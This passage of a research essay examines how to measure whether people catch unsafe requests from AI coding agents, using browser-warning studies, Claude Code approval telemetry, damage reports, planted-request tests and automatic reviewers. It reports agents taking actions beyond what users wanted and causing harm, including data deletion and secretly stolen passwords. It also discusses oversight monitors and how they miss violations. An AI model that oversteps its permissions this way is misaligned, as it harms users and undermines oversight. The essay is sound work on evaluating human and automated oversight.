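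*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) studied a newer version that uses a model to predict which requests a person is very unlikely to grant. In a sample of more than 20 million prompts, people granted only about 1% of the requests the model quietened. The researchers describe this as 99% precision because they count every request that people did not grant as a correct prediction.

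The survey by Harbach and colleagues makes that description doubtful. It collected 13,109 usable responses from Chrome users who had just received a quiet prompt, and 51% of them had not noticed it before the survey appeared. Roughly 6,600 were asked whether they would allow the request. Of these, 25% said they were very or extremely likely to, and only 40% of all 6,600 chose a useful first step for doing so. Harbach and colleagues suggest that people's intentions may differ from their behaviour, but some people may have missed the prompt or not known how to respond.

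Only 1.3% of the people invited to the survey agreed to take part, and they may have cared more about permissions than the rest. The survey's questions were also hypothetical, and saying that one would allow a request takes less effort than allowing it. The survey and telemetry are still more useful together than apart, because unnoticed requests would have looked like refusals in the telemetry alone.

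A company that moves an agent's approval prompts to a side panel should record whether each one was approved, denied, seen but unanswered, or never seen. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether approvals fell because fewer people noticed the prompts.

### Why an effect may shrink in a product

Chrome's redesigned warning kept nearly all of its benefit after release. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62% with the new one, and was still 61% several months later. This 25-point increase was close to the 27-point increase in the experiment. The experiment had taken place in the real product, with people making their own decisions, so their situation changed little at release.

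Small studies of agent prompts have no such advantage, and selective publication can exaggerate their results further. Suppose a card truly reduces unsafe approvals by 8.3 percentage points, and many teams test it with 20 people per display and six unsafe requests each. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, an observed difference would need to be about 16 points to be statistically significant. About 17% of teams would find a significant benefit, and their estimates would average about 20 points. If only those teams published, a company that adopted the card because of their results would get less than half the benefit it expected.

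With 152 people per display, the average statistically significant estimate would be about 9.3 points, much closer to the true effect. Larger studies help, and so does publishing every result, because the overestimates and underestimates then average out.

A second cause of shrinkage is that a product's prompt covers only some of the agent's actions:

reduction across all unsafe actions = share that reach a prompt × reduction at the prompt

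If prompts are off in 25% of sessions, and standing rules approve half of the unsafe actions in the rest, only 37.5% of unsafe actions reach a person. An improvement of 8.3 percentage points at the prompt then becomes 3.1 points overall, even if people respond as they did in the study. Habituation could reduce the improvement further.

### Approval rates for coding agents

Published telemetry on agent approvals is scarce. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Neither post states the sample, the period or how approvals were counted. The increase could mean that people became less careful, that the agent made fewer questionable requests, or that Anthropic counted differently.

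An approval rate alone cannot show how often people make mistakes, because it mixes two kinds of request:

overall approval rate = (1 − *p*) × legitimate approval rate + *p* × unsafe approval rate

Here *p* is prevalence. Each row below gives an overall approval rate of 93%.

| Prevalence | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0% | 93.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 93.4% |
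| 1% | 100% | 92.9% |

The first row describes perfect reviewers and the last describes people who approve every unsafe request. If 1% of requests are unsafe, the overall rate differs by only one percentage point between catching all of them and catching none. To tell these cases apart, someone has to label the requests as safe or unsafe.

Anthropic argues that the 97% rate suggests users click reflexively, partly because they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The comparison gives some support to this view, but people may reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler approach. They have less reason to object to a routine command that carries out work they have already requested. Either figure could therefore be high or low for reasons unrelated to safety.

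The approval rate is more useful as a measure of burden. At 93%, people answer about 14 prompts for each one they refuse, and at 97% they answer about 33. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance for designers of browser features, suggests that a prompt is useful when some people reasonably decline it and others allow it. By that test, many of Claude Code's prompts may be unnecessary even if every approval was correct.

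Labelled examples can also be a biased sample. To test its automatic reviewer, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The reviewer allowed 17% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Each action was found because an employee had denied it or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits violations that people approved and nobody noticed, which matter most for judging human approval.

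### Damage reports without a denominator

Public reports of damage reveal some of these missed violations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

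User approval contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Six involved both. These counts are evidence that both problems occur and are worth studying, but they can't be used to estimate how often either causes harm, because the total number of sessions or approvals is unknown.

Combining the reports with usage figures from elsewhere does not give a reliable estimate of the risk of switching off prompts. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, and Anthropic states that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed. Comparing these figures would suggest that switching off prompts adds almost no risk, but the reports cover 13 products over two years, and sessions without prompts may be longer or involve different work. People who knowingly accepted the risk may also be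 less likely to report the damage.

Comparisons between products have the same flaw. The reports include 97 about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but a product with more users, or a more active public forum, will attract more reports even if its agent is equally safe.

Public reports also over-represent damage that people can see. In reports that made clear whether the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, about 10% noticed later and 8% never noticed. The unnoticed cases came from security researchers and mostly involved secretly stolen passwords and keys. In ordinary use, the unnoticed share could be much larger. These reports are therefore useful for choosing experimental scenarios, but not for estimating rates.

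### Randomised rollouts

A company can measure the effect of a new display by giving it to a random share of users and comparing them with everyone else over the same period. The periods have to match because behaviour also changes for other reasons. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% in different weeks while the warning stayed the same, probably because the list of dangerous websites changed. If a team had introduced a new warning during that time and compared the rates before and after, it could have mistaken a change like this for an effect of the new warning.

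When people choose their own settings, differences in their results may not be caused by the settings. Anthropic found that, at business customers that had adopted auto mode, developers who used it submitted about 25% more code changes for review than those who didn't, but more productive developers may have been more willing to try it. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

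The second comparison is also limited because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with auto mode. The published percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

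Random assignment prevents self-selection, but unsafe requests are still scarce. To detect a fall in the unsafe approval rate from 60% to 50%, a company needs about 384 independent unsafe requests for each display. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, the company must collect about 384,000 requests per display and identify the unsafe ones.

A detector can reduce the amount of labelling. At the detection and false-alarm rates that Hossain and colleagues measured, it would flag about 16,300 of the 384,000 requests, including 343 of the 384 unsafe ones. But the 41 it would miss may also be the hardest for people to recognise. They would make up about 1 in 9,000 of the unflagged requests, so a random sample of 5,000 of those would probably contain none. The company could then claim an improvement only for the kinds of violation that its detector detects.

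An experiment in a deployed product can assign displays to individuals or to whole organisations. Administrators can set Claude Code's default permissions for a whole organisation, and colleagues may copy each other's rules. Assigning by organisation keeps one group's display from affecting the other group, but it provides less independent information because people in one organisation tend to work in similar ways.

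The main ethical difficulty with labelling is that someone has to read the requests. Chrome's telemetry left out the names of the websites people visited, which protected their privacy but prevented the researchers from separating attacks from false alarms. An agent's requests can contain source code, customers' details and private messages, so a company should label only sessions that users have agreed to share, even though those users may not be typical.

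Users in a rollout rarely know that they are in an experiment, so the company must also limit the harm from a display that turns out worse. Felt and colleagues tested only warnings that they expected to improve adherence, monitored the results closely, and planned to stop if adherence fell. After the experiment, they decided not to test the weaker designs on users of the public version. An agent's maker would need a rule for stopping the test if users approve too many harmful actions or reject too many legitimate ones, since blocking legitimate work can also do harm.

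### Planted requests

A planted request is a fake request to approve an unsafe action, which a researcher inserts among real requests. Researchers know in advance that it is unsafe, so they don't have to search for rare violations. Anthropic tested this method with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it could not do any damage.

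The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%) and approved it in the other 910. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused. With one decision per person, this sample puts the human refusal rate between about 12% and 16%.

This is the strongest published sign that people approve dangerous agent commands, but it does not show how often they do so in everyday use. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they may have trusted the study's environment to be safe, as participants in the browser studies did. Developers working on their own projects might refuse more often. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity and criterion are unknown. An independent replication would be especially valuable because Anthropic was arguing for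 replacing manual approval with its own product.

Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the research on habituation. But Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show each one. If testers who approved quickly were also more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than the number of prompts they had seen. Placing the commands at random points would separate these effects.

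A developer could run the same test on users of its product who have agreed in advance. The software would hold back a real request, show a planted one in its place, record the answer, explain immediately that it was a test, and then show the real request. It would also plant matching legitimate requests, so that researchers could measure unnecessary refusals. People should be able to leave the programme at any time, and their employers should not see individual results, because they could easily use a test of the display to judge employees.

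Adding tests also changes how often users see unsafe requests. If 1 real request in 1,000 is unsafe and the product adds one test for every 200 requests, about five in six of the unsafe requests that people see will be tests. Some users will become more careful, but others may decide that anything alarming is probably a test and approve it, which could cause real damage. Researchers can look for either change by comparing people who get tests from the start with people who get only one, several weeks later.

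Planted requests also vary in how realistic they are. A command that obviously deletes a database tests whether users read requests at all. To catch the problem with sending raw invoice rows to an approved auditor, users must compare the file with an earlier instruction. Developers who test only the first kind of request could report excellent vigilance while their users continue to approve the second.

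### Reversals as outcomes

People sometimes undo an action after approving it, by restoring a file, withdrawing a permission or discarding a change. These reversals are real decisions and take no extra effort to collect. They can also reveal preferences that an outside rater would miss, since the person reversing the action knows what they wanted.

Most reversals may have nothing to do with safety. Suppose people approve 1,000 actions, of which 10 are unsafe, and later reverse half of the unsafe ones and 2% of the others. Only 5 of their roughly 25 reversals will concern unsafe actions. If a new display halved the number of unsafe approvals, total reversals would fall by just 10%. Asking users a short question when they reverse an action, such as whether the agent did something they had not asked for, would help to separate the reasons, though few may answer.

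Counting reversals also misses the worst outcomes. Where *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* could determine whether people recovered from the damage, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable. People can't undo a password leak, and they won't reverse an action if they never discover it was wrong. A clearer display might also increase reversals by helping people recognise their mistakes sooner, so a rise is not always a bad sign.

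Researchers should divide reversals by all the requests or users assigned to a display, not only by approvals. A stricter display changes which actions users approve, so the approved actions are a different selection, as were the prompts seen by Yan's rule writers, for the same reason.

Staging can make reversals easier to study. The experimental file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. A product built this way could record which changes people discard at the final review, before those changes do any harm. Staging files would not cover emails, payments or leaked data. If the company's software detects that an approved action has damaged something, the company has to tell the user at once, even though waiting would show whether the user would have found the damage alone.

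### When users switch prompts off

A display can also affect whether people keep using prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. In June 2026, 49.5% of users of the command-line version had written their own rule to allow some of these commands automatically.

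Suppose users of an existing prompt bypass it in 25% of sessions and approve 60% of the unsafe requests they see in the others. If unsafe actions are equally common in both kinds of session, 70% of them run. A new card reduces the unsafe approval rate to 50%, but it takes longer to read, and people now bypass prompts in 40% of sessions. An analysis of answered prompts would show an improvement of 10 percentage points, although 70% of unsafe actions still run.

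Researchers avoid this error with an intention-to-treat analysis, which groups everyone by the display they were assigned, whether or not they kept it on. The analysis needs a record of unsafe actions in sessions without prompts, so the company has to monitor those sessions as thoroughly as sessions with prompts. Time spent using each setting matters too, because one person who bypasses prompts all day may run more commands than several who leave them on.

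Removing the option to switch prompts off would produce cleaner data but would force interruptions on people who had chosen to avoid them. It might also lead people to act where researchers can't observe them. Felt and colleagues worried that some people would respond to Chrome's new warning by opening another browser, and they had no direct way to count how many did. Someone frustrated by an approval prompt can similarly move to a different agent or copy the command and run it by hand.

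A new default setting can suddenly change which users see approval prompts. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. In this mode, an automatic reviewer decides most requests, and manual approvals return after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Many of the remaining prompts will come from sessions where the agent has repeatedly tried something questionable, or from users who deliberately chose to review every action. Results from the older, routine prompts may not apply to either group, so researchers should record the permission mode and product version with every decision.
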